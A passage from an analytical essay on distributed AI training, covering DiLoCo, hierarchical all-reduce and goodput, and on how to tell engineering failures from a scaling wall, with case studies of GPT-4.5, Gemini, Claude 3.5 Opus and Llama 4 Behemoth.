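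Delay can also keep a GPU from using a fast link's full capacity. If the GPU waits for each message to arrive before sending the next, its sending rate can't exceed the message size divided by the delay. Over 500 kilometers, 8-megabyte messages would move at no more than 3.3 gigabytes a second, even with a network card that can send 50. Messages would have to be about 120 megabytes to reach the card's full speed. Li and colleagues tested real GPUs with up to 500 kilometers of spooled fiber between them, and larger messages came closer to full speed. But a two-gigabyte all-reduce needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometers.

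Losing a packet also means resending more data over long distances, because the sender in this kind of network usually repeats the lost packet and everything it sent after it. Over 500 kilometers, a 400-gigabit card would have sent about 240 megabytes before it could detect the loss, compared with about 4 megabytes for a 40-microsecond delay. Li and colleagues also find that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside a building. Bland notes in *AI Infra at Meta* that steering packets around congestion also gets harder, because more of them can arrive in the wrong order.

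### Which parts of training can cross a long link

Tensor parallelism works poorly over long links because it needs frequent exchanges of data. The same is true of expert parallelism, which spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips, and context parallelism, which splits long texts. Meta keeps all three inside one zone. In its 100,000-GPU runs, it put pipeline stages in different zones and used data parallelism between buildings.

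Data parallelism is easier to spread out because the GPUs can send the gradients for one layer while they compute those for the next. Hierarchical all-reduce also shrinks the traffic. It works in three stages:

1. The GPUs at each site add up their own gradients, and each GPU keeps one portion of the site's total.
2. Matching GPUs at different sites exchange and add these portions.
3. The GPUs at each site share the finished portions with each other.

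With 12 replicas at two sites, a single ring would send 3.7 terabytes each way over the long link. The hierarchical version sends 2 terabytes because only one total per site has to cross the link. This lowers the required speed to 0.8 terabits a second.

Nvidia used this method to train Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn. The two sites together reached over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site, and MFU fell only from 51% to 49%. Because the training was fully synchronous, this is good evidence that a distance of 1,000 kilometers between sites is not a barrier in itself. It is weaker evidence for runs on 100,000 GPUs, which would have many more failures and much more traffic.

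Pipeline parallelism can also span distant sites, as Microsoft researchers and academic groups have recommended. The sites exchange intermediate results for every token instead of gradients. If a model passes 16,384 two-byte values per token between stages, a batch of 16 million tokens sends 0.52 terabytes forward and the same amount back. These amounts are well below 3.7 terabytes, but they assume that each token's results cross the link only once in each direction. Meta's usual schedule gives each stage several separate groups of layers, so the results cross repeatedly. Ten crossings each way would transfer 5.2 terabytes forward and 5.2 back.

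Whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism should run over the long link depends on the model. Li and colleagues compared the two on a link oversubscribed 16 to 1. Data parallelism was 28% faster for a dense model with 17 billion parameters, and pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts. Adding experts increases the gradients that data parallelism sends, but not the size of the intermediate results that pipeline parallelism sends for each token. The tests used 64 and 128 GPUs, and in both the choice made little difference until oversubscription exceeded about 4 to 1, which is more than the 2.8 to 1 in the cluster that Salpekar and colleagues describe.

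### DiLoCo: many local steps, then one exchange

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets each site train separately for many steps before it exchanges anything. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method at Google DeepMind. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, usually a version of Adam. The sites don't communicate.
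3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is called the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer applies this average to the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

In symbols, if θ is the starting weights, θₘ is the weights at site m after H steps, and M is the number of sites, then

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

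new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites train it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that average from 1.00 would give 0.92, the same as averaging the two weights. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, so the weight also keeps some of its movement from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

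In tests with eight groups of accelerators, DiLoCo performed as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. If the trillion-parameter example exchanged data every 500 steps, its average traffic would fall from 1.5 terabits a second to about 3 gigabits a second. But all the weights would still have to be sent between data centers at the end of each round. On a link of 3 gigabits a second, the exchange would take about as long as the 500 training steps, so the GPUs would be idle about half the time.

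Streaming DiLoCo removes most of this wait. It divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps, and the sites keep training while a fragment is being sent. In Google's recent experiments, the sites exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step. At that rate, the trillion-parameter example would need about 61 gigabits a second.

The sites can also round the outer gradients from 16 bits to 4, which would cut this to 15 gigabits. In a small model, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss on held-out data by 0.09%, while rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32% and made the model almost useless.

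### Letting each site run at its own pace

In both versions, a slow or broken site still holds up the others at the next exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. Each site, or "learner", sends its progress to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. That program updates a fragment as soon as a minimum number of learners have reported, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that missed updates receives them when it returns.

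The minimum can be a single learner, but then the program should wait briefly for more. In a test with two generations of Google TPUs running at different speeds, a minimum of one with no extra wait reduced the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait, no longer than one training step, brought the score back to 37.0 without making any learner stop.

Asynchronous training also makes debugging harder, because the result depends on which learners send their updates in time. A second run on the same data would give different weights, so engineers couldn't use replay to find a faulty chip. Google's system records the order of events so that a replay can repeat it and produce identical weights.

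*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulates failures on 1.2 million chips and estimates goodput of 88% with eight learners. The announcement of the work compares this with 27% for conventional training, a figure that assumes every failure stops all the chips. In the paper, conventional training that drops the affected chips and continues, as Google and Meta already do, reaches 58%.

The simulation also assumes that each chip causes an interruption once a year, about six times as often as the GPUs in Prometheus. At the Prometheus rate, a million chips would cause interruptions about as often as 160,000 do in the simulation. For 150,000 chips, the paper gives 98% for eight learners and 88% for conventional training that drops broken chips. Decoupling still helps, but much less than the announcement suggests.

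A site that returns after a long failure needs a recent copy of the weights and optimizer state. By the paper's estimate, the copy is three times the size of the weights, or 6 terabytes in the trillion-parameter example. Sending it at 1.5 terabits a second takes 32 seconds. In a synchronous run, the other sites may have to wait during the transfer, unless a healthy replica at the same site can supply the copy. Decoupled learners keep training.

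### Does DiLoCo make models worse?

When sites train separately, their weights drift apart, and averaging them could lose some of what each site learned. Outer gradients from different learners are almost perpendicular, so if eight learners each produce an outer gradient of length 1, the average is only about 1/√8, or 0.35, long. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages lengths and directions separately, so that updates don't shrink as learners are added. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

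Tests so far suggest that any drop in quality is small and doesn't grow with model size. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo and predicted that it would often reach a lower loss than ordinary training on the same amount of data. The prediction held for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, with over 100 times less communication.

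The 2026 paper compares ordinary training with eight decoupled learners at three sizes. The table gives average scores, in percent.

| Model size | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The paper concludes that the two methods perform equally well at every size. The text results support this, but the decoupled models did slightly worse on images in all three comparisons. More training may close the gap. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, the decoupled version outperformed the other on both text and images.

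Other results are less clear. After further training to follow instructions, a decoupled 5-billion-parameter model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary one, but did much better on math. With 16 learners instead of eight, the small model's image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6, so splitting a run among many sites may make the model worse. The paper also cites a contrary result from Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo performed worse than ordinary training from the start.

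Benchmark averages can't detect small differences either. Ordinary 5-billion-parameter models that differed only in their simulated failures had image scores between 58.5 and 59.4. A loss 0.01 too high, which in the earlier example wastes about a tenth of the compute, could easily go unnoticed in that much variation. The largest model in these comparisons had 10 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest models today, so a developer who used DiLoCo for a giant run would be extrapolating from much smaller models.

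### What companies have demonstrated

The largest tests and the longest distances come from different companies.

| Company | What it ran | Distance | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 and later runs on about 100,000 GPUs | Buildings in one region | Every step |
| Meta | Short test on 98,000 GPUs | Four nearby buildings | Every step |
| Nvidia | 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs | About 1,000 kilometers | Every step |
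| Google | 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners | Four regions of the United States | DiLoCo |

Google connected its four regions at only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and training ran about as fast as it did with all the learners in one data center. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. At 5 gigabits a second, one exchange of gradients for 12 billion parameters takes over a minute. The comparison favors Google's method, and the paper calls it "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange for more bandwidth. Nvidia's result shows that conventional training can work well over a similar distance when the link is fast enough.

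Google had also trained Gemini Ultra synchronously across several data centers by 2023. In its paper on the model, Google said that the network between the sites was fast enough for this, but gave no distances.

**OpenAI and Microsoft** have published less about distance. OpenAI's engineers have said that GPT-4.5 needed more than one cluster. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) reports that both companies use the MRC network, which routes around broken links, in their largest training clusters and have trained recent frontier models on it. The design can connect well over 100,000 GPUs with two layers of switches, but this doesn't show whether a run can span distant regions.

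**Meta** has said the most about its plans. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes a layer of switches that joins several sites into one cluster and can carry petabits (thousands of terabits) a second. Meta uses a different type of network between regions. The company trained its Muse Wonder models on Prometheus, whose GPUs occupy several connected buildings, so its largest known runs of 2026 follow the same pattern as Llama 4. Training across regions hundreds of kilometers apart is still a goal.

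Smaller companies have begun to sell fast links over moderate distances. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) describes an 83-kilometer fiber link between two WhiteFiber data centers, with a capacity of 136 terabits a second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes 0.8 milliseconds to make that trip through fiber, so the equipment adds very little delay. Haim (2026), in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, calls it the first commercial long-distance deployment of its kind. Companies that supplied the system published both pages, and the figures describe the link's performance, not a large training run.

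A link like this has about 90 times the capacity needed to carry the gradients in the trillion-parameter example. For sites this close, a developer who can afford the fiber has little reason to accept DiLoCo's uncertain effect on quality just to save bandwidth. The case for DiLoCo is stronger when the links are slow, or when a run has so many accelerators that stopping all of them for each failure would waste more compute than using a slightly worse training method.

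## How can an engineering failure be told from a scaling wall?

A scaling wall would affect every well-run training run above some amount of compute, while an engineering failure affects only the runs that have the fault. Lost time is fairly easy to tell from a wall because it only reduces the compute that goes into the model. Bugs, corrupted weights and overcautious settings are harder to tell from a wall because they can also raise the loss at a given number of tokens. A lab can run tests to tell them apart, but outsiders rarely have the data to do so.

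### What each problem does to the loss

Engineers usually plot loss against the number of tokens a model has trained on. Unlike some other problems, an interruption doesn't change the shape of this curve, because it adds hours to the run but no tokens. The run either finishes late or ends with fewer tokens than planned.

| Problem | Loss at a given number of tokens | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
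| Lost time | Normal | A late finish, or fewer tokens than planned |
| Corrupted numbers | Normal or higher, sometimes after a spike | A replay on other machines gives different results |
| Software bug | Usually higher | A replay usually gives the same results, but a fix lowers the loss |
| Cautious settings | Higher, with few spikes | Small models with equally cautious settings also do worse |
| Scaling wall | Higher, but only above a certain scale | Other labs' runs of that size also land above the curve |

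A loss well below the forecast also needs investigating, because some bugs probably make the loss misleadingly low. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) warns about code that leaks a trace of the tokens the model is supposed to predict. Small models may be unable to exploit the leak, but larger ones can learn to exploit it and then fail in baffling ways.

Abandoned runs leave no public curve, which can mislead people about scaling in two ways. If labs publish only the runs that worked, scaling looks smoother than it is. But if a lab quietly drops a broken run, outsiders see only that no larger model has appeared, and may conclude that scaling has stopped.

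### How much can lost time explain?

The answer depends on the exponent *a* in the scaling law. Earlier examples used 0.1, but the widely used Chinchilla law implies a higher value. It has separate exponents for parameters and data, which Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* gives as 0.34 and 0.28. For a developer who balances the two, the exponent for compute is

a = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

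Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable loss by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, a cut of 29%. Suppose a developer pays for ten times as many GPU-hours as in its previous run, which lost no time. The table shows the results at different levels of goodput, including the 44% Meta estimates for synchronous training and the 85% it reports for Muse Wonder. The last column is the exponent someone would calculate from the GPU-hours paid for.

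| Goodput | Compute used, relative to previous run | Cut in removable loss | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 27% | 0.14 |
| 44% | 4.4 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1 | none | 0 |

At 85% goodput, lost time barely changes the apparent scaling exponent. At 44%, the exponent appears to fall by a third, which could easily be mistaken for the start of a scaling wall. Plotting the loss against the compute the run actually used brings the exponent back to 0.15.

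Lost time also can't look like a scaling wall for long, because the curve keeps bending only if goodput keeps falling. If the next run is ten times larger again and also has 44% goodput, it uses ten times as much compute as this one, and its removable loss falls by the full 29%. Goodput would have to drop to 10% to cancel the whole benefit of a tenfold increase.

Slow machines have the same effect by lowering MFU. If MFU fell by a quarter and goodput was 85%, the run would use 6.4 times the earlier run's compute and cut the removable loss by 24%.

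A run that stops early can have a loss slightly above the scaling curve, even when engineers count only the compute it used, because its model has seen too few tokens for its size. Developers also usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which makes the loss fall faster, and a run that stops before then misses this drop. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no final drop when they kept the learning rate constant.

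### Measuring the part that lost time does not explain

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a calculation that can separate lost time from everything else. The company trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size and fits a curve, f(C), that predicts loss from compute. For a new run that used compute C′ and reached loss L′, it calculates

efficiency gain = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

The numerator is the compute that the ladder's recipe would need to reach the same loss. Microsoft AI uses this ratio to compare model designs. A result of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more compute.

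The same formula can measure how far a disappointing run fell short. Suppose the run with 44% goodput cut the removable loss by only 12%, instead of 20%. On the curve, a 12% cut takes 2.3 times the compute of the previous run. The new run used 4.4 times as much, so its efficiency was 2.3/4.4, or about 0.53. The 4.4 already accounts for lost time, which reduced it from 10, so engineers would have to look for a bug, corruption, poor settings or a wall to explain the remaining shortfall.

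### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

This calculation works only if the fitted curve is accurate. Suppose *E*, the loss that no amount of compute removes, is 1.69 and the previous run ended at a loss of 2.00. With *a* = 0.15, ten times the compute should lower the loss to 1.91. At 44% goodput, the loss would fall only to 1.94, 1.5% above the forecast. If scaling had stopped completely, the loss would stay at 2.00, 4.7% above the forecast.

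Published forecasts can be wrong by that much. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted scaling laws to small models and predicted the loss of larger ones. The Chinchilla formula was off by 2.68% on average, and the paper's own formula by 0.50%. *Skaling* (2026) reports an average error of 0.60% for another new formula, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error. In the example above, an error of 2.68% is more than half the difference between normal scaling and none. A lab that relied on the Chinchilla formula might not notice the effect of 44% goodput on its results, and could mistake a bad forecast for a partial wall.

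A forecast is most useful if the lab fixes it before training, because then nobody can choose a curve that suits the result. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has done this at least twice. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a forecast made from runs that took 300 times less compute was within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that a later model with 129 billion parameters finished with a loss below the forecast of 2.252.

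Each of these runs used about 10^23 operations, which 100,000 H100s could do in 42 minutes at an MFU of 40%. A two-month run on that cluster would be about 2,000 times larger. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the pilot runs, and that having to estimate *E* adds uncertainty. Marin's results are good evidence that careful forecasts can work, but not that they stay within 0.2% for the largest runs.

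A fault in a pilot run can also bend the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) examines how an error at one scale carries over to a larger one, treating the scaling law as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose that a lab has five pilot runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, and wants a forecast for 100 times the compute of the largest. If it knows *E* and fits the line by ordinary least squares, then:

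- removable loss that is 1% too high in the largest pilot run raises the forecast by 1%
- the same error in the smallest pilot run lowers the forecast by 0.6%

A bug in the giant run could go unnoticed if it also affected the largest pilot run, because the forecast would already be too pessimistic. A bug in only the smallest pilot run could make the forecast too optimistic, so that a giant run that was working properly looked as if it had hit a scaling wall.

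Some fitting errors matter much less. Open Athena found that a standard method for choosing the amount of training data is biased even with perfect measurements. In a simulation with a realistic range of model sizes, the method recommended 2.9% too few tokens for a run 1,000 times larger than the biggest pilot. But loss barely changes near the best balance of model size and data, so this error would raise the removable loss by less than 0.01%.

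Even when a forecast is accurate, engineers need other tests to find out why a training run missed it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a consistent pattern of errors can come from a change in how models scale, from the mix of training data or from a problem with the optimizer.

### Retraining small models on the same software

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a bug that could have passed for a small scaling wall. The company was training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 H100s. After about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than the older, 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had at the same point. The loss curve looked fine and the test scores were still rising, but too slowly.

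The team had already tested most of its changes, but not tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 hadn't needed because it fitted on one GPU. They trained a model of SmolLM2's size on the new software with and without tensor parallelism, and the loss was higher with it. They found that the GPUs sharing a layer all used the same random seed, so different parts of the layer started with related weights. After they gave each of those GPUs a different seed, the two versions matched.

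Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 from the beginning and lost about a trillion tokens of work, or 9% of the planned run. It expected that, without the fix, SmolLM3 would be no better than SmolLM2 despite costing almost twice as much to train. Someone who saw only the results for those two models could have concluded that larger models had stopped improving.

Earlier tests on models with three billion parameters had missed the bug, presumably because every model in those tests had it. The same could happen with a scaling ladder: if all the small models have the fault, their curve is too high, and the giant run may match the lab's prediction exactly. The SmolLM3 team could detect the bug only because it had results from older software.

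Tests on small models can also miss bugs. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes faults that slightly degrade a small model but cause major problems in a large one. The essay relies mostly on practical experience, but other cases support it, such as the torch.sum bug at OpenAI, which appeared only on certain unusual data. If a small model trains normally on the same software, a bug is less likely, but engineers can't rule one out.

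To estimate the effect of cautious settings, the lab can train small models with both those settings and the best ones it can find. Correcting the giant run's result afterward is harder, so a giant run with poor settings is a weak test of the scaling law. *Small-Scale Experiments* tried to predict the loss of larger models at many settings, and no method was as accurate as an ordinary scaling law at the best settings.

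### Comparing the whole loss curve

A lab can compare a large run with smaller ones before it has the final loss, because their loss curves can have nearly the same shape. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, found this when they divided each curve by its final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves matched when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule and an optimizer that averaged its updates over the same fraction of the run.

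The final loss isn't known during training, so the team scaled the new model's loss curve to fit a small model's curve between 25% and 50% of the way through training. Any later gap between the two curves could be a warning.

Comparison with a small model's loss curve exposed a bug in the training of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The larger model's ordinary loss curve showed a problem only after 90% of training, but the comparison showed that it had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. By testing different batch sizes, the engineers traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which appeared only when each chip processed certain amounts of data at once. They fixed the code and restarted from before the error, and the loss then followed the small model's curve closely.

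The method can also reveal poor settings. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that badly chosen settings could clearly disrupt the match between curves even when they only slightly worsened the scaling law.

But a gap between the curves can appear when nothing is broken. Some larger Cerebras models moved away from the reference late in training because they had become unusually good at predicting their training text. Their loss on held-out text was normal.

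The comparison could also miss a bug that raises the loss by the same percentage throughout the run, because scaling the curve to fit the reference removes the difference. A forecast of the final loss could still detect the bug. The largest model in these experiments had only 3.9 billion parameters, so the method needs testing on much larger models.

### Replaying steps after a restart

Microsoft AI uses ordinary restarts to get some of the benefits of deterministic replay, the method ByteDance uses to find faulty chips. Its training software gives exactly repeatable results, so when a run restarts from a checkpoint, engineers compare the losses on the repeated steps with the original losses. This takes almost no extra time because the run has to repeat those steps anyway.

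If replaying the same training steps gives a different result, the mismatch usually points to a faulty chip, as in ByteDance's replays. If the results match, random hardware errors in those steps are unlikely, but the cause could still be either a software bug or a real scaling wall, because both would usually give the same result twice.

To look for bugs, Microsoft AI also keeps detailed records from training a set of reference models. After changing its software, it retrains the models and checks that the loss, gradients and weights exactly match the records. Any unexpected difference shows that the change affected the arithmetic. The check can't expose a mistake that was already in the software when the company made the records.

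Replay also can't detect problems with the data. Microsoft AI found that larger models scale worse on text with a lot of repetition because they run out of new information sooner. From the loss alone, this could look just like a scaling wall, even on perfect hardware. Removing duplicates improved the loss and later results on reasoning tests, so a lab should try better data before concluding that more compute no longer helps.

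### What can an outsider check?

Outsiders with enough chips can apply most of these tests to a fully open run. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that Marin records its settings, code versions, data and results, so anyone can retrace or repeat the training. Marin's published account of the run also describes a period of unstable loss between about steps 70,000 and 80,000 and how the team resolved it.

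For a closed model, outsiders usually can't replay steps or train small models on the same software. They often don't know the final loss, the number of tokens or the goodput, so they can't plot the run's loss against its compute. If a lab published a forecast of the loss before training and the actual loss afterward, outsiders could at least compare the two.

Most outsiders have to rely on benchmark scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy to within three percentage points on average for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. That is accurate enough to detect a serious failure, but the relationship between compute and scores can change with the training data or the test setup. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that scores on a multiple-choice test can also stop rising while the loss is still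 falling.

A product may also disappoint only because extra compute brings weak returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that scaling laws have shown this from the start. With an exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much compute.

For an outsider, the best test is often to compare labs, since a scaling wall should affect all of them and not only the one whose run failed. If another lab reports a loss on the predicted curve at the same scale, a general limit probably didn't cause the failure.

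### How much should one bad run change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how to update a belief after new evidence:

odds of a wall after a bad run = odds before × P(bad run if there is a wall) / P(bad run if there is no wall)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a scaling wall, or odds of 1 to 4. They expect a giant run to go badly 95% of the time if there is a wall, and 40% of the time if there isn't, because of engineering trouble. A bad run then multiplies the odds of a wall by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which raises the probability from 20% to 37%.

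If engineering trouble spoiled only 10% of runs, the same result would raise the probability of a wall to 70%. A bad run is therefore much stronger evidence of a wall after it has passed the tests above, because engineering trouble is then a less likely explanation. People who mistake a bug for a wall are often treating an unchecked run as if it had passed every test.

The opposite mistake is to blame engineering for every disappointing run. Someone who does this is in effect assuming that a bad run is just as likely without a scaling wall as with one. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so no number of bad runs would count as evidence of a wall.

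A good run can be more informative than a bad one. Suppose a run has a 5% chance of matching the scaling curve if there is a wall and a 60% chance if there isn't. One run that matches the curve would lower the probability of a wall from 20% to about 2%.

Several bad runs are stronger evidence of a wall than one. With the first set of numbers, three independent failures would raise the probability of a wall to 77%. But labs buy the same chips, use many of the same software libraries and train on overlapping text, so the same problem could affect all three runs, which makes them weaker evidence than independent failures would be.

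Finding a bug is only weak evidence that a disappointing run was an engineering failure. Engineers look hardest for bugs after a disappointing result, and in a giant run they will nearly always find some. If they would find one 90% of the time when there is a wall and 95% of the time when there isn't, finding one hardly changes the odds. The evidence is much stronger if fixing the bug restores the expected loss, as it did at Cerebras. A lab that blames a bug should publish the loss it expects from the repaired run before starting that run.

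## Which troubled runs were read as signs of a wall, and what went wrong?

Five disappointing or missing models between late 2024 and late 2025 contributed to the public debate about a scaling wall, but none establishes that one exists. GPT-4.5's results look mostly like normal diminishing returns at a very high price. Design and data errors probably spoiled Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. OpenAI recovered from the trouble it had with pretraining in 2025. Anthropic and Google have published too little to explain the other two cases, Claude 3.5 Opus and an upcoming version of Gemini.

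### GPT-4.5, known as Orion

OpenAI finished a first round of training on a model code-named Orion in September 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished that November as *Trouble ahead?*. Two people familiar with the model said it had missed the company's targets. It did badly on coding questions that were not in its training data, and it was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5.

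*How OpenAI and rivals are overcoming limitations of current AI models*, a Reuters report carried by Fast Company Middle East the same month, reported a similar view from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company. He said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. But Reuters also listed hardware failures, power shortages and a lack of new text among the problems with giant runs, so a wall was one of several possible explanations.

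Many commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall. heise online titled its article *The end of scaling*. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, wrote for a Georgetown institute that evidence was mounting of an end to explosive growth in AI. Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, treated the absence of GPT-5 as the clearest evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed, saying "There is no wall" (quoted in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*).

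OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in the accompanying paper, then deleted the line within hours. In notes on the model, Lockwood calls it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. In the 2026 podcast *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, Bell still describes it as a $500 million flop.

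OpenAI's engineers gave a very different account in their recorded conversation of April 2025. According to TIMEWELL's summary of the talk, failures became about ten times as frequent in the move from 10,000 GPUs to 100,000, and some were of types that the hardware vendors had never seen. Ten times as many GPUs would produce that increase if each failed as often as before. No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to train across several. Amin Tootoonchian said the software was at the edge of what the team could keep up with.

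Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the talk, says that failure rates were high early in the run, while the hardware was new, and dropped significantly later. At one point OpenAI's status tracker estimated that the run would take two years. The estimate fell after engineers fixed several problems and training sped up. The torch.sum bug caused further problems.

Despite all this, the engineers said that the loss had fallen predictably and that scaling laws would probably hold for a long time. If they are right, there was no wall, and the faults delayed OpenAI without doing much harm to the model. But OpenAI published a loss forecast and a result for GPT-4 and not for GPT-4.5, so the public cannot check the engineers' account.

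The loss measurement is also open to doubt. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that OpenAI discovered during the GPT-4.5 run that the private code it uses to measure loss included parts copied from public sources. The model had memorized those parts, so its loss on them was too low. OpenAI could have removed the copied code and measured again, but it hasn't said whether it did.

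The scaling law predicts a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's engineers said that each whole number in a GPT name stands for about 100 times more compute, so half a number stands for about ten times more. With an exponent of 0.15, each tenfold increase multiplies the removable loss by 0.71. If GPT-3.5's removable loss were 1.00, GPT-4's would be 0.71 and GPT-4.5's would be 0.50. The first step lowers the loss by 0.29 and the second by 0.21, even though both follow the same law.

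Users made an even harsher comparison, since by early 2025 they could judge GPT-4.5 against both GPT-4o and o1, a model that spends extra time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* says that GPT-4.5 does not reason this way and that the company expected to combine the two approaches later.

A shortage of data probably contributed. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on too little code to train on. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that training on synthetic data (text written by other models) made Orion too similar to its predecessors. In the talk, OpenAI's engineers said that data now limited some aspects of their models more than compute did.

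Running out of data could eventually produce a wall, but it should have raised GPT-4.5's overall loss only modestly. If GPT-4 had the right balance of parameters and data, and OpenAI then spent ten times the compute on a larger model with no new data, the removable loss would still fall by about 25% under the Chinchilla law, compared with 29% with enough data. Another tenfold increase, again without new data, would lower it by only 15%. A data shortage would therefore be much easier to see in GPT-4.5's successor.

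Most likely, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling law implied, and buyers wanted more for the price. This explanation deserves only moderate confidence because OpenAI has not published the model's loss. The early reports are weak evidence against it, because they relied on insiders' impressions before OpenAI had finished refining the model. OpenAI's engineers said that when something in the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

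### Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus in late 2024

Bloomberg's report also covered Google and Anthropic, which made Orion look like part of a wider pattern. Three people said an upcoming version of Gemini was not meeting Google's internal expectations. Google DeepMind replied that it was pleased with its progress.

Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, then removed the promise from its website. One person told Bloomberg the model did better than the older Opus, but not by as much as it should have given its size and cost. Anthropic called the removal a marketing decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would bet on scaling laws continuing but was not certain.

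Neither company has explained these results in terms of loss, compute or faults, so the cause is unknown. The complaint about Opus is about both quality and cost, so it is weak evidence about the loss.

It now seems unlikely that Google or Anthropic hit a lasting wall. A year later, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, called Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world. The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* attributes Gemini 3's quality to Google's improved pretraining, the stage where gains had supposedly stopped. But better methods could explain that success as well as more compute could, so it doesn't show that the 2024 recipe would have kept working.

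### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 but never released Behemoth, the largest. In May, Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had delayed its release from June to "fall or later". Parekh, in *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama LLM AI difficulties*, quotes the Journal as saying that "training challenges" had delayed the model, and that Meta's engineers feared it would not match the company's public claims.

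The delay raised doubts inside Meta about its spending on AI, but senior executives blamed the team that built the model. Meta did not comment to Fortune. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou of the research firm SemiAnalysis give the most detailed explanation, listing several mistakes in the design and the data.

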